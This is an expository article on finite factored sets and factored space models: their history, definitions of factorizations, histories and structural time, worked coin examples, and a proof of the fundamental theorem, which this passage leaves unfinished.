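# Factored space models and the extensions of finite factored sets

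## Finite factored sets and the work that extended them

A finite factored set is a finite collection of possible worlds together with a way of writing that collection as a product of independent parts, much as 12 can be written as 3 × 4. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in 2021 to infer from statistics which features of the world come before others, without deciding in advance what the features are. In December 2024, Garrabrant and five co-authors presented factored space models, which restate the theory in the ordinary vocabulary of probability. Other work since 2021 has extended the theory to infinite spaces and connected it to older methods of causal inference, which try to learn from data what causes what.

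Most of those older methods go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes and effects as a graph. Garrabrant kept much of Pearl's aim but dropped the graph.

### Variables, independence and causal graphs

Tossing two coins has four possible outcomes, which we can number 0 (both tails), 1 (only the second heads), 2 (only the first heads) and 3 (both heads). The set of all possible outcomes, {0, 1, 2, 3}, is the *sample space*. A *random variable* is a function that gives each outcome in the sample space a value. For example, the result of the first coin is a random variable whose value is tails on 0 and 1, and heads on 2 and 3. A *partition* divides a set into non-empty parts that do not overlap and together contain every element. Here, {0, 1} and {2, 3} form a partition of the sample space.

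Every random variable yields a partition of the outcomes, in which two outcomes are in the same part when the variable has the same value on both. The first coin yields {0, 1}, {2, 3}, and the second yields {0, 2}, {1, 3}. Whether the coins match is also a variable, with parts {0, 3} and {1, 2}. It is a function of the two coins together, and most of the problems with causal graphs come from variables that are functions of others.

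Two variables are independent, under a given probability distribution, if learning one leaves the odds of the other where they were. *Conditional independence* is the same thing within each value of a further variable. X and Y are independent given Z if

P(X = x, Y = y | Z = z) = P(X = x | Z = z) · P(Y = y | Z = z)

for all x and y and every z of positive probability. Suppose a bag holds one coin bent towards heads and one bent towards tails, and someone draws a coin and tosses it twice. The two tosses are dependent, because a head on the first toss is evidence that the heads-prone coin came out of the bag. Given which coin it was, they are independent. Conditioning can also destroy independence: two separate coins are independent, but anyone who learns that they match can read the second off the first.

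A *causal graph* has variables as its nodes and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no route along the arrows that leads back to its start. One example is rain → wet road → accidents. Such a graph constrains the probabilities through the *Markov condition*, which requires each variable to be independent of all its non-descendants given its direct causes. In the example, once one knows whether the road is wet, rain gives no further information about accidents. (If rain also blinds drivers, that is false, and the graph needs another arrow.)

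The Markov condition implies more independences than it lists, and *d-separation* is the test that finds all of them. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024), which extends Garrabrant's theory, states the test compactly. A walk through the graph from X to Y can follow arrows in either direction and revisit nodes. A node on the walk is a collider if the walk's two arrows at that node both point into it. The walk connects X and Y given Z if its colliders are exactly the nodes on it that belong to Z. If no walk connects them, X and Y are d-separated given Z.

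The walk from rain to accidents has no collider, so it connects the two until we condition on the wet road. In the graph first coin → match ← second coin, the middle node is a collider, so the coins are d-separated until we condition on whether they match. This agrees with the probabilities above. Verma and Pearl proved more generally that X and Y are d-separated given Z exactly when they are independent given Z in every distribution that satisfies the Markov condition.

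*Faithfulness* is the converse condition on a single distribution, requiring every independence in it to follow from the graph. Two fair coins and their match variable violate it. The first coin is independent of the match variable, since the coins match half the time whichever side the first one shows, yet an arrow joins the two nodes. This independence disappears if the second coin is biased, so it depends on the particular probabilities. A graph that meets both conditions for a distribution is a *perfect map* of it.

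*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that when some variables determine others, there is generally no causal graph that satisfies both the Markov condition and faithfulness. For example, suppose the variables are the temperature in Celsius, the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and ice-cream sales. Given the Celsius reading, the Fahrenheit reading gives no more information about sales, and vice versa. A graph on these three variables that implies both facts has no arrow between sales and either reading, so it also wrongly implies that sales are unrelated to temperature. The paper's main example is an image, in which the positions of objects (the variables we would like to reason about causally) are functions of the pixels (the variables we have).

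### The 2021 definition

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) opens with the complaint that Pearl's methods need somebody to supply the variables. These methods infer the order of causes from a joint distribution over a list of variables. If the list is bad, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom, correct inference afterwards cannot repair it. Garrabrant proposed starting with a bare set of outcomes and admitting every partition of it as a variable. Many of those partitions are functions of one another, and the basic tools of Pearl's theory cannot infer an order among such variables without data from interventions, so Garrabrant needed something other than a graph.

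The replacement is a set of coordinates. A *factorization* of a non-empty set S is a set B of partitions of S, each with at least two parts, that meets one requirement: however one picks a single part from each partition in B, exactly one element of S lies in all the picked parts. The partitions in B are the *factors*, and the pair (S, B) is a *factored set*. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has exactly four factorizations:

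- {0, 1}, {2, 3} together with {0, 2}, {1, 3}: the first coin and the second coin.
- {0, 1}, {2, 3} together with {0, 3}, {1, 2}: the first coin and whether the coins match.
- {0, 2}, {1, 3} together with {0, 3}, {1, 2}: the second coin and whether the coins match.
- The single partition {0}, {1}, {2}, {3}, which Garrabrant calls the trivial factorization.

In the first of these, picking "first coin heads" and "second coin tails" means picking {2, 3} and {0, 2}, which share only outcome 2. The three two-part partitions together do not form a factorization, because no outcome lies in all of {0, 1}, {0, 2} and {1, 2}. A partition with parts of different sizes, such as {0}, {1, 2, 3}, cannot be a factor either. According to MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the transcript of the talk in which Garrabrant presented the theory, all the parts of a factor must have the same size, and the numbers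 of parts in the factors multiply to the size of S. A set with a prime number of elements therefore has only its trivial factorization.

The number of factorizations grows quickly across composite sizes. A set of six elements has 61, a set of eight has 1,681 and a set of twelve has 13,638,241. Factorization is such an elementary notion that Garrabrant expected to find this sequence in the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, but it was missing. MIRI added it in April 2021.

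A factorization defines notions of independence and time. The *history* of a partition is, roughly, the smallest set of factors that determines which of its parts an outcome is in. Two partitions are *orthogonal* if their histories share no factor, and one is *before* another if its history is contained in the other's. If the two coins are the factors, each coin's history is just itself, so the coins are orthogonal. The match variable depends on both coins, so it comes after each of them. If the factors are instead the first coin and the match variable, the four outcomes are the same, but the second coin now depends on both factors, so the match variable comes before it.

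So the direction of time depends on the factorization, and only the data could favor one factorization over another. They do when both coins are biased and tossed separately. The coins are then independent of each other, but neither is independent of whether they match. This fits the factorization into two coins and rules out both factorizations that use the match variable as a factor. With two fair coins, all three variables are pairwise independent. No factorization makes all three pairwise orthogonal, and the three two-factor factorizations fit the data equally well.

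Garrabrant's fundamental theorem of finite factored sets justifies this sort of reasoning. Conditional orthogonality is a condition on the histories of two partitions X and Y within each part of a third partition Z. By the theorem, X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when they are independent given Z in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. This is the counterpart for factored sets of Verma and Pearl's theorem for graphs, but it covers every partition of the set, even when some are functions of others.

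### From partitions to variables

Few probabilists think in partitions, and most of the later work restates the theory in terms of functions, which hardly changes the finite mathematics. MIRI's transcript already mentions that a factored set can be set up either by starting from S and breaking it into factors or by starting from the factors and multiplying them together. The 2021 definition follows the first route. Mayer (2023), in *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, took the second. There the factors are plain sets, the space is their Cartesian product, and functions on that space, which Mayer called features, replace partitions. A feature corresponds to the partition that groups outcomes by its value, and replacing the feature with that partition loses only the names of the values. For example, Celsius and Fahrenheit readings are the same partition but two variables in the language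 of functions, each derived from the other.

The 2024 paper uses a third vocabulary. Its *factored space* is a sample space written as a Cartesian product, and its *background variables* give the value of each factor. The table lists its terms beside those of the two earlier vocabularies. In the slides for the 2021 talk, Garrabrant matched most of the terms in the first two columns.

| Causal graphs | Finite factored sets (2021) | Factored space models (2024) |
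|---|---|---|
| A given list of variables | All partitions of a set | All random variables on the sample space |
| Directed acyclic graph | Factored set | Factored space |
| No direct counterpart | Factor, as a partition | Background variable |
| Deterministic node | Coarser partition | Derived variable |
| Ancestor | Before | Earlier in structural time |
| No common ancestor | Orthogonal | Structurally independent |
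| d-separated given Z | Conditionally orthogonal given Z | Structurally independent given Z |

In the 2021 paper, Garrabrant writes the finer of two partitions as the greater one, against the usual convention, because a finer partition distinguishes more. The match with graphs in the first column is also looser than it looks in a table. An arrow in a causal graph marks a direct cause, and factored sets have no notion of direct cause. "Before" is closer to ancestry. If X is before Y and Y is before Z, then X is before Z, but the formalism doesn't represent whether Y was a step on the way.

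A factored space *model* consists of a factored space and a function from it to the possible observations. The function is needed because observed outcomes need not be the points of the underlying product, a distinction the 2021 paper already drew. Someone who hears only whether the two coins matched, for example, has two possible observations, but the underlying space has four points. Inference means finding what all the models that fit the data have in common.

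### What the 2021 work left undone

Infinite sets were the most visible gap. Garrabrant thought the theory of infinite factored sets "both interesting and important" but left it out of the paper, whose main results require finiteness. This requirement excludes a temperature on a continuous scale and an endless sequence of coin tosses. With infinitely many factors, a smallest set of factors that determines a variable may not exist, so extending the theory took more than repeating the original proofs.

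It was also unclear whether a computer could carry out the inference even in the finite case. Suppose we know from data which variables are orthogonal and which are not, and we want to know whether X comes before Y in every factored set that fits. The underlying set can be arbitrarily larger than the set of observations. A search through ever larger candidates may find a counterexample, but if it has not found one, there is no evident point at which it can stop. Garrabrant did not know of a bound on the size of the candidates one has to check, and so did not know whether the problem was decidable, meaning that some algorithm always ends with the right answer.

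Garrabrant's theory also had no equivalent of Pearl's "do" operator, which represents an intervention, where somebody sets a variable from outside. For example, hosing down the road changes the chance of accidents but not the chance of rain. Garrabrant's theory did have independence and an order in time, and some early remarks on when a counterfactual change to a variable is well defined. In March 2022, on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared, Chris van Merwijk asked what the equivalent of "do" was.

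### Who took the questions up

Most of the dates here come from LessWrong's index page *Finite Factored Sets*. Garrabrant's talk appeared on 23 May 2021, followed by a series of longer posts that began in June and ended on 31 August with a list of open problems. On 9 September, Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published *Countably Factored Spaces* (2021), the first attempt at the infinite case. Appel replaced finite sets with compact metric spaces, a class that includes closed intervals of real numbers, allowed countably many factors, and argued that history, orthogonality and time all carry over. Garrabrant's own paper came out the same month.

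For some time after that, most of the work explained the existing theory. Daniel Filan had already worked through two examples of conditional orthogonality in July 2021, and Thomas Kehrenberg tried the theory on toy problems in March 2022. Garrabrant returned to counterfactuals in a November 2022 post. That December, Magdalena Wache published *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, which explains the theory through diagrams. It has the most votes of any post on LessWrong's index, ahead of Garrabrant's original talk.

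The largest single advance on the open problems came from Matthias G. Mayer's bachelor's thesis at the University of Kaiserslautern, *Causality with Deterministic Relationships*. Mayer announced it on 24 July 2023, about two years after the 2021 paper, in *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*. Besides changing from partitions to functions, the thesis proves that inference is decidable. It also converts Pearl's causal structures into factored form, so that d-separation in the graph is equivalent to conditional orthogonality in the product. It defines interventions in the converted spaces, and these yield the same probabilities as the original structure. For infinite spaces, it covers only independence without conditioning.

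Mayer then worked on the missing half in a series of posts. A post of 2 October 2023 gave a counterexample to the obvious definition of conditional histories in infinite spaces, one of 5 October offered a definition that works, and one of 12 November extended the fundamental theorem to them. In a forum comment, Mayer gave a practical reason for this work, which is that one may want to infer a variable that takes a continuum of values if real-valued data points lie almost on a straight line. The name "Logical Time Theory" was also suggested for the whole subject in those comments, but it did not catch on. Early in 2024 J Bostock worked on the link with graphs in the opposite direction, in two posts (23 January and 3 February) on how to get from finite factored sets to Bayes nets, which are the graphs described above used as models of probability.

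Garrabrant, Mayer, Wache, Leon Lang, Sam Eisenstat and Holger Dell named factored space models in a paper dated 3 December 2024. Three of the six had published on the theory before, and Garrabrant had thanked Eisenstat for feedback on the 2021 posts. The paper's central theorem restates Garrabrant's from 2021, and its use of functions on a product and its translation of causal graphs had both appeared in Mayer's thesis. Garrabrant and colleagues present the theorem as a generalization of the one for d-separation. They emphasize abstraction, where large-scale variables are functions of small-scale ones, and give less attention to inferring time, originally the theory's main appeal.

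Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence* dates from the same month and has since been revised. According to the version of 15 April 2025, Mayer submitted a form of it to the University of Bonn as a master's thesis. Mayer announced the paper on LessWrong on 7 July 2025. It removes the restriction to finite spaces for conditional independence as well, and its short account of the finite theory closely follows the six-author paper. Mayer refers readers to that paper for direct proofs of the finite results without measure theory.

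Neither work seems to have appeared in a journal yet. Mayer's 2025 bibliography lists the six-author paper as submitted to the *Journal of Causal Inference*, and the IT University of Copenhagen's research database still listed it as a preprint in April 2026.

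## Writing a system as a factored space and computing histories

The first step in writing a system as a factored space is to choose the factors. Factors have to be independent of one another, and variables of interest rarely are, so using one factor per variable usually fails. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Garrabrant recommended thinking of the factors as independent sources of randomness. If Y depends partly on X, one factor holds whatever goes into X, and another holds the extra randomness that goes into Y.

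Take the bag with two bent coins again, and suppose the heads-prone coin lands heads 80% of the time and the tails-prone coin 40% of the time. The two tosses are dependent, so they cannot both be factors. These three can:

- **Coin**: heads-prone or tails-prone, with probability 1/2 each.
- **First luck**: "heads anyway" (probability 0.4), "tails anyway" (0.2) or "as the coin leans" (0.4).
- **Second luck**: the same three values with the same probabilities.

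The first toss is now a function of the coin and the first luck. The heads-prone coin comes up heads on "heads anyway" and "as the coin leans", so its probability of heads is 0.8. The tails-prone coin comes up heads only on "heads anyway", which has probability 0.4. The second toss depends on the coin and the second luck in the same way. The product of the three factors has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 outcomes. If the person tossing never finds out which coin it was, only four observations are possible, and the observation function maps each of the 18 outcomes to the pair of results it produces. Two heads then have probability ½ · 0.8² + ½ · 0.4² = 0.4, and each of the other three pairs has probability 0.2.

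We could not have done this with the four observations alone, because none of the three two-factor factorizations of a four-element set has independent factors here. For instance, the first toss is heads with probability 0.6 and the tosses match with probability 0.6, but both happen with probability 0.4, not the 0.36 that independence would require.

### The definitions

A *factored space* consists of a finite set I of labels, a non-empty finite set Ωᵢ for each label i, and the Cartesian product Ω of all the Ωᵢ. An outcome ω in Ω is a tuple with one coordinate ωᵢ for each factor. The *background variable* Uᵢ is the function that maps ω to ωᵢ. For a set J of factors, U_J is the tuple of their background variables.

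Every random variable on Ω is a function of the background variables, though it may depend on only a few of them. Y is a *derived variable* of X if Y = g(X) for some function g. For example, the number of heads is derived from the pair of tosses.

A *factorizing distribution* is a probability distribution P on Ω under which the background variables are mutually independent:

P(ω) = ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(ωᵢ),

where Pᵢ is a distribution on the single factor Ωᵢ.

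Let Q be a distribution over a finite set O of observations. A *factored space model* of Q is a factored space Ω together with a function f from Ω to O, such that some factorizing distribution P satisfies P(f = o) = Q(o) for every observation o. The three-factor description of the bag is a factored space model of the distribution with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

Every distribution has at least one model, because we can take O itself as the only factor, let f map each observation to itself, and set P equal to Q. A single factor meets the requirement of mutual independence automatically. But this model is uninformative. Every non-constant variable depends on the one factor, so no two such variables are structurally independent and none comes strictly before another. Finding a model therefore proves nothing about the system, and we need to ask whether some model has enough separate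 factors to account for the independences in the data.

### Why a history needs more than determination

Without conditioning, the *history* of a variable X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine X. For example, the history of the first toss is {coin, first luck}. "Smallest" means that every other set of factors that determines X contains this one, which is a stronger condition than having the fewest members.

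The set also has to work for every outcome. Suppose the factors are two ordinary coins and X is whether at least one of them shows heads. If the first coin shows heads, that is enough to determine X, but the history of X still contains both coins. In the interview with AXRP, Garrabrant made the same point about searching through a string of bits, where one has to specify in advance every bit one will use.

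When we condition on an event, a variable's history must do more than determine the variable. Suppose we learn that the two coins match. They are then the same variable, and Mayer uses this example to show that no factorizing distribution makes them independent, except degenerate ones in which a coin always lands the same way. But each coin's value still determines that coin, so if determination were enough, the histories would be {first coin} and {second coin}. These share no factor, so we would have to call the coins independent given that they match.

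The same example has a second problem. Given that the coins match, {second coin} also determines the first coin. The only subset of both {first coin} and {second coin} is the empty set, which determines nothing, so there is no smallest determining set.

Garrabrant's remedy is a condition on the event. A set J of factors *disintegrates* an event C if

C = C_J × C_K,

where K is the set of all the other factors, C_J is the set of values that U_J takes somewhere in C, and C_K is the same for U_K. In other words, one can check whether an outcome is in C by checking its coordinates in J and its remaining coordinates separately.

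Equivalently, J disintegrates C exactly when, for any outcomes s and t in C, the outcome with the J-coordinates of s and the remaining coordinates of t is also in C. Garrabrant calls the function that combines s and t in this way the chimera function. If C is the event that the two coins match, combining the first coin of heads-heads with the second coin of tails-tails gives heads-tails, which is not in C. So {first coin} does not disintegrate C, and neither does {second coin}.

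J *generates* X given C if J disintegrates C and the values of the factors in J determine X among the outcomes in C. The history H(X | C) is the smallest set of factors that generates X given C. For the matching coins, the empty set doesn't determine the first coin, and neither coin alone disintegrates the event, so the history of the first coin is {first coin, second coin}. The second coin has the same history, so the coins are no longer wrongly classed as independent.

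Without conditioning, C is all of Ω, which is already a product, so every set of factors disintegrates it and the extra condition makes no difference. In a comment on MIRI's June 2021 post on orthogonality and time, Chris van Merwijk asked whether Garrabrant could define generation simply by determination. Garrabrant replied that this would work for variables on the whole set but not for variables on a subset.

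Under this condition, X always has a smallest generating set given C. The set of all factors generates X, so there is at least one generating set. Suppose J and K both generate X given C, and take any s and t in C. The hybrid with K-coordinates from s and the rest from t is in C and has the same value of X as s. A second hybrid, with J-coordinates from the first hybrid and the rest from t, is also in C and has the same value of X. It takes from s only the coordinates in both J and K, so the intersection of J and K generates X too. Since there are finitely many generating sets, the intersection of all of them also generates X, and it is the smallest.

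Mayer explains the link between product shape and independence in terms of which outcomes are possible. Let P be a factorizing distribution that gives every outcome positive probability. If U_J is independent of the other background variables given C, then each value U_J can take in C can occur with each value the others can take in C, so C is a product. Conversely, if C is a product, then learning that C happened means learning one fact about the factors in J and a separate fact about the rest, so the two groups remain independent given C.

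### Computing a history

It's easier to find a history by looking at the event first and the variable second than by testing every subset of factors. The definition of disintegration is symmetric in J and the remaining factors, so the complement of a set that disintegrates C also disintegrates C. The hybrid argument above shows that intersections of disintegrating sets also disintegrate C, and therefore unions do too. So the factors have a finest division into *blocks* such that C is a product with one part for each block. The sets that disintegrate C are exactly the unions of blocks.

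The history H(X | C) consists of the blocks on which X depends within C. X depends on a block if two outcomes in C differ only in that block and have different values of X. Every generating set must contain every block on which X depends. The remaining blocks can be left out because C is a product of the blocks, so they can be changed one at a time without leaving C or changing X. Mayer used a related approach in the thesis behind *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, defining conditional histories through a smaller factor space that the event induces, and found that this shortened some of the proofs.

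One can find the blocks by hand by counting elements. C always lies inside C_J × C_K, so the two sets are equal exactly when they have the same number of elements. If C is the event that two coins match, it has 2 outcomes, but each coin takes 2 values in C, so the product has 2 × 2 = 4 elements. The sets therefore differ, and the coins form a single block.

Conditioning on the sum of two coins (heads counts as 1 and tails as 0) gives different answers for different values:

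- **Sum 0.** The only outcome is tails-tails. The count is 1 = 1 × 1, so each coin is its own block. The first coin does not vary, so it depends on neither block and its history is empty.
- **Sum 1.** The outcomes are heads-tails and tails-heads. The count fails, as 2 is not 2 × 2, and the coins form one block. The first coin varies within that block, so its history contains both coins.
- **Sum 2.** The only outcome is heads-heads, and the first coin's history is empty again.

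By symmetry, the second coin has the same histories. A conditional history is defined for an event, so conditioning on a variable Z means computing one history for each value of Z. Two variables are structurally independent given Z if their histories are disjoint at every value. The two coins are not structurally independent given their sum. Their histories are disjoint at sums 0 and 2, where the sum determines both coins, but overlap at sum 1, where either coin determines the other. The table lists these and other histories for the same two coins, numbered 1 and 2.

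| Event | Blocks | History of coin 1 | History of coin 2 | History of whether they match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | {1}, {2} | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} |
| Coins match | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | empty |
| Sum is 0 or sum is 2 (each separately) | {1}, {2} | empty | empty | empty |
| Sum is 1 | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | empty |
| Coin 1 is heads | {1}, {2} | empty | {2} | {2} |

Histories can therefore grow or shrink under conditioning, and the bag of bent coins shows both. Suppose we learn that the first toss was heads. Three combinations of coin and first luck allow this: the heads-prone coin with "heads anyway" or "as the coin leans", and the tails-prone coin with "heads anyway". The second luck can still take any of its three values with each combination, so the event has 3 × 3 = 9 outcomes and the second luck splits off as its own block. The coin does not split off from the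 first luck. It takes 2 values in the event and the other two factors take 6 combinations, so a split would require 2 × 6 = 12 outcomes. The blocks are therefore {coin, first luck} and {second luck}.

Before the toss, the history of the coin was {coin}. Given heads, it is {coin, first luck}, because if the coin was tails-prone, the first luck must have been "heads anyway". The second toss depends on both blocks, so its history now contains all three factors.

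If we instead observe that the coin is heads-prone, the event is a product in which all three factors are separate blocks. The first toss then depends only on the first luck, and the second toss only on the second luck. Their histories both contained the coin before, but now they are disjoint, which agrees with the independence of the tosses given the coin.

There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split n factors into two non-empty groups, so each added factor roughly doubles the time it takes to check them all.

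A few rules save work. For the joint variable (X, Y), the history is the union of the separate histories:

H((X, Y) | C) = H(X | C) ∪ H(Y | C).

This holds because changing a block can change the pair only by changing X or Y. For instance, the pair of tosses from the bag has the history {coin, first luck, second luck}. All the histories in the rule must be conditional on the same event.

If Y is derived from X, then H(X | C) contains H(Y | C). The converse is false. When two coins are tossed, the variable recording whether they match and the pair of results both have both coins in their history, but knowing whether the coins match does not determine the pair. Garrabrant also proves that if X and Y are structurally independent given C, meaning H(X | C) and H(Y | C) are disjoint, then conditioning on Y as well as C does not change the history of X. For example, conditioning on a separate third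 coin does not change the histories computed for the first two.

### Structural time

X is *before* Y in structural time if H(Y) contains H(X), and strictly before Y if H(Y) also contains other factors. In the bag example, the coin is strictly before each toss, and each toss is strictly before the pair of tosses. Neither toss is before the other, since each has a luck factor that the other lacks. Two different variables are simultaneous if they have the same history. For example, the pair of results from two ordinary coins is simultaneous with whether the results match.

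Garrabrant shows that one can define the same order from independence alone. X is before Y exactly when every variable that is structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X. If H(Y) contains H(X), any set of factors disjoint from H(Y) is also disjoint from H(X), so the condition holds. If H(X) has a factor that H(Y) lacks, the background variable of that factor is structurally independent of Y but not of X, so the condition fails. By the fundamental theorem, we could therefore state the order purely in terms of probability.

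Garrabrant regards the definition of this order through independence as a natural account of time that also holds outside factored sets. The case for this is partly intuitive. If everything unconnected with Y is also unconnected with X, then everything that went into X also went into Y. The history of X is also the set of factors that are before X, though Garrabrant admits that this argument is circular and only partly justifies the terms. In the interview with AXRP, Garrabrant compared factors to prime numbers, because nothing is strictly before a factor except constant variables. In a factored space built from a causal graph, an ancestor is before its descendants, so the order includes the usual order of causes and effects.

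The treatment of summaries provides a further argument. A derived variable can never be later than the variable it is derived from, so a coarse description of something comes no later than a detailed one. A case that Filan put to Garrabrant on AXRP shows why this order makes sense. Someone playing Go predicts what a move will lead to, and then makes the move because of the prediction. If the prediction is a function of what actually happens, it is natural to draw an arrow from the result to the prediction. But there are also arrows from the prediction to the move and from the move to the result, so the graph has a loop. Garrabrant answered that the arrow from the result to the prediction points the wrong way, because the prediction is the coarser version and so is no later than the result. If the prediction is only a noisy guess, it is not a function of the result, and the theory does not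 require that order.

I think these arguments support calling it an order of dependence more than calling it clock time. One reason is that the order is relative to the choice of factors, as it was for the two coins and their match, and we cannot always settle that choice from data. We can model the same two tosses from the bag with only two factors. One is the first toss, with probability 0.6 of heads. The other is a luck factor for the second toss, with values "heads anyway" (probability 1/2), "tails anyway" (1/3) and "same as the first toss" (1/6). This also gives the four results probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. In this model the first toss is strictly before the second, and swapping the roles of the tosses gives a third model in which the second is strictly before the first. We cannot tell from the probabilities of the results which of the three models is right.

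In the comments on MIRI's post, van Merwijk pointed out some sharper differences between structural time and physical time. One example is a field that evolves by a law that works equally well in both directions of time, with the field's values at time 0 as the factors. The field at a given place at time 2 depends on a wider region of the initial state than the field there at time 1, so it is later in structural time. The field at time −2 is later than the field at time −1 for the same reason. Structural time therefore gets later in both directions away from time 0, which van Merwijk thought captured the symmetry of the law rather well. More strangely, the field at time 1 is before the field at time −2, the reverse of their order in physical time.

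Van Merwijk's last example was a computer that calculates a deterministic function. If we consider only the outcomes in which the computer works properly, its output is a function of its input, so the output is no later than the input in structural time, even though the computer has to read the input first. Van Merwijk expected this result to disappear once we also allow outcomes in which the computer fails, and on balance considered it a feature of the theory.

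## Testing which independences the structure forces

Structural time depends on whether one history contains another, and structural independence on whether two histories overlap. We write X ⊥ Y | Z for structural independence given Z, which requires

H(X | Z = z) ∩ H(Y | Z = z) = ∅

for every value z that Z can take.

For each value z of Z, we find the blocks of the event Z = z, then mark the blocks on which X depends and those on which Y depends. Every history is a union of blocks, so the two histories overlap exactly when some block has both marks. The test fails if this happens for any value of Z.

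Suppose someone tosses coin 1, coin 2 and a third coin called the selector. A board shows coin 1's result if the selector lands heads and coin 2's result if it lands tails. The coins are the factors 1, 2 and S, and the board is a function of all three. The table gives the histories of coins 1 and 2 under several conditions. They are the same when the board shows tails.

| Event | History of coin 1 | History of coin 2 | Overlap |
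|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | {1} | {2} | none |
| Board shows heads | {1, 2, S} | {1, 2, S} | all three factors |
| Board shows heads, selector is heads | empty | {2} | none |
| Board shows heads, selector is tails | {1} | empty | none |

The event in the second row has four outcomes. Within it, each coin takes 2 values and the other two coins take 3 combinations of values. Splitting off any coin would require 2 × 3 = 6 outcomes, so all three coins form one block, and coins 1 and 2 are not structurally independent given the board. They are structurally independent given both the board and the selector, because their histories are disjoint at all four combinations of board and selector values.

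d-separation misses this. In the graph with an arrow from each coin to the board, the walk coin 1 → board ← coin 2 connects the two coins as soon as we condition on the board, whether or not we also condition on the selector. That is the right answer for the graph, which allows any rule for filling in the board, including rules that use both coins at once. The factored space contains the actual rule.

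### What the test guarantees

For variables X, Y and Z on a finite factored space, the fundamental theorem is that X ⊥ Y | Z holds if and only if X and Y are independent given Z under every factorizing distribution.

*Soundness* means that if the histories are disjoint, X and Y are independent given Z under every factorizing distribution. *Completeness* is the converse, that if the histories overlap, X and Y are dependent given Z under at least one factorizing distribution. Together they make it possible to settle a question about infinitely many distributions with a finite number of comparisons between finite sets. Garrabrant's 2021 paper and the six-author paper of 2024 prove the theorem differently.

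The guarantee covers only distributions that make the factors independent. In the bag of bent coins, the two tosses pass the test given the coin because each has its own luck factor. If the same flick of the wrist affects both tosses, the two luck factors are dependent and the test result no longer applies. Choosing better factors fixes this, for example by making the flick a factor too.

The definition also allows X and Y to be the same variable. A history is disjoint from itself only if it is empty, and the history of X given an event is empty only if X is constant on that event. So X ⊥ X | Z holds exactly when X is a function of Z, as Garrabrant also notes.

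### Soundness

It's enough to consider one event C of the form Z = z. Let J be the history of X given C, and let K be the set of all other factors. By the definition of a history, C = C_J × C_K. Under a factorizing distribution P that gives C positive probability, this product form carries over to the conditional probabilities. For a in C_J and b in C_K,

P(U_J = a, U_K = b | C) = [P(U_J = a) / P(U_J ∈ C_J)] · [P(U_K = b) / P(U_K ∈ C_K)].

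The right-hand side is the product of a term involving only J and a term involving only K, so U_J and U_K are independent given C. Within C, X is a function of U_J. If the history of Y is disjoint from J, it lies inside K, so Y is a function of U_K within C. Functions of independent variables are independent, which proves soundness.

### Completeness

The converse is that if X and Y are independent given C under every factorizing distribution, then their histories are disjoint. This is harder to prove because the assumption is not stated in terms of products or sets of factors. The 2024 proof uses the effect of changing a single factor's distribution. All the distributions below give every outcome positive probability, so conditioning on C is always defined.

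Take two factorizing distributions P and Q that differ only in factor i. Their average, R = ½P + ½Q, is also factorizing, because it has the average of Pᵢ and Qᵢ in factor i and the distributions that P and Q share in the other factors. (If P and Q differed in two factors, this would usually fail, since averaging would make those factors dependent.) Let A be the event X = x and B the event Y = y. A and B are independent given C under P, Q and R. For R, this means

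R(A ∩ B ∩ C) · R(C) = R(A ∩ C) · R(B ∩ C).

Now substitute ½P + ½Q for R and multiply out. The terms that contain only P cancel because A and B are independent given C under P, and the terms that contain only Q cancel likewise. Dividing what remains by P(C) · Q(C) gives

P(A ∩ B | C) + Q(A ∩ B | C) = P(A | C) · Q(B | C) + Q(A | C) · P(B | C).

By independence under P and Q, the left-hand side equals P(A | C) · P(B | C) + Q(A | C) · Q(B | C). Rearranging gives the *mutual exclusion* identity:

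(P(A | C) − Q(A | C)) · (Q(B | C) − P(B | C)) = 0.

So changing one factor's distribution may change the probability of A given C or that of B given C, but not both.

Two coins break this rule when we condition on their matching. If both coins are fair, each shows heads with probability 0.5 given a match. If we bias coin 1 to land heads 80% of the time and leave coin 2 fair, the probability of two heads is 0.4 and of two tails 0.1, so each coin shows heads with probability 0.8 given a match. Neither bracket is zero, so the coins are dependent given a match under at least one factorizing distribution.

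The identity deals with one pair of distributions at a time, which leaves a gap. Factor i might affect A from one starting point and B from another. Suppose it does. Then there are distributions P and Q that differ only in factor i and disagree about A given C, and distributions P′ and Q′ that differ only in factor i and disagree about B given C. To rule this out, we blend the pairs. For each λ between 0 and 1, let P^λ be the factorizing distribution with

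(1 − λ)Pⱼ + λP′ⱼ

in each factor j, and build Q^λ from Q and Q′ in the same way. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the pair (P^λ, Q^λ) moves from (P, Q) to (P′, Q′), and throughout, its two members differ only in factor i. They agree about A given C exactly when

P^λ(A ∩ C) · Q^λ(C) − Q^λ(A ∩ C) · P^λ(C) = 0.

With n factors, each outcome's probability is a product of n terms linear in λ, so the left-hand side is a polynomial in λ of degree at most 2n. It is nonzero at λ = 0, because P and Q differ on A, so it has at most 2n roots. The corresponding polynomial for B is nonzero at λ = 1, so it also has at most 2n roots. Since λ can take infinitely many values, the two blends differ on both A and B for some λ, which contradicts the mutual exclusion identity. Mayer credits Garrabrant with this one-step argument, which replaced an induction.

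Call factor i *relevant* to X given C if changing only that factor's distribution can change the distribution of X given C. The argument so far shows that no factor is relevant to both X and Y given C. To finish the proof, we need to show that the factors relevant to a variable given C are exactly its history given C.

A factor outside the history is never relevant. If J is the history of X given C, and K is the set of remaining factors, then C = C_J × C_K and X depends only on U_J within C. The distributions of the factors in K then cancel out of P(X = x | C).

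For the other direction, let R now be the set of relevant factors and N the rest. R must determine X within C and disintegrate C.

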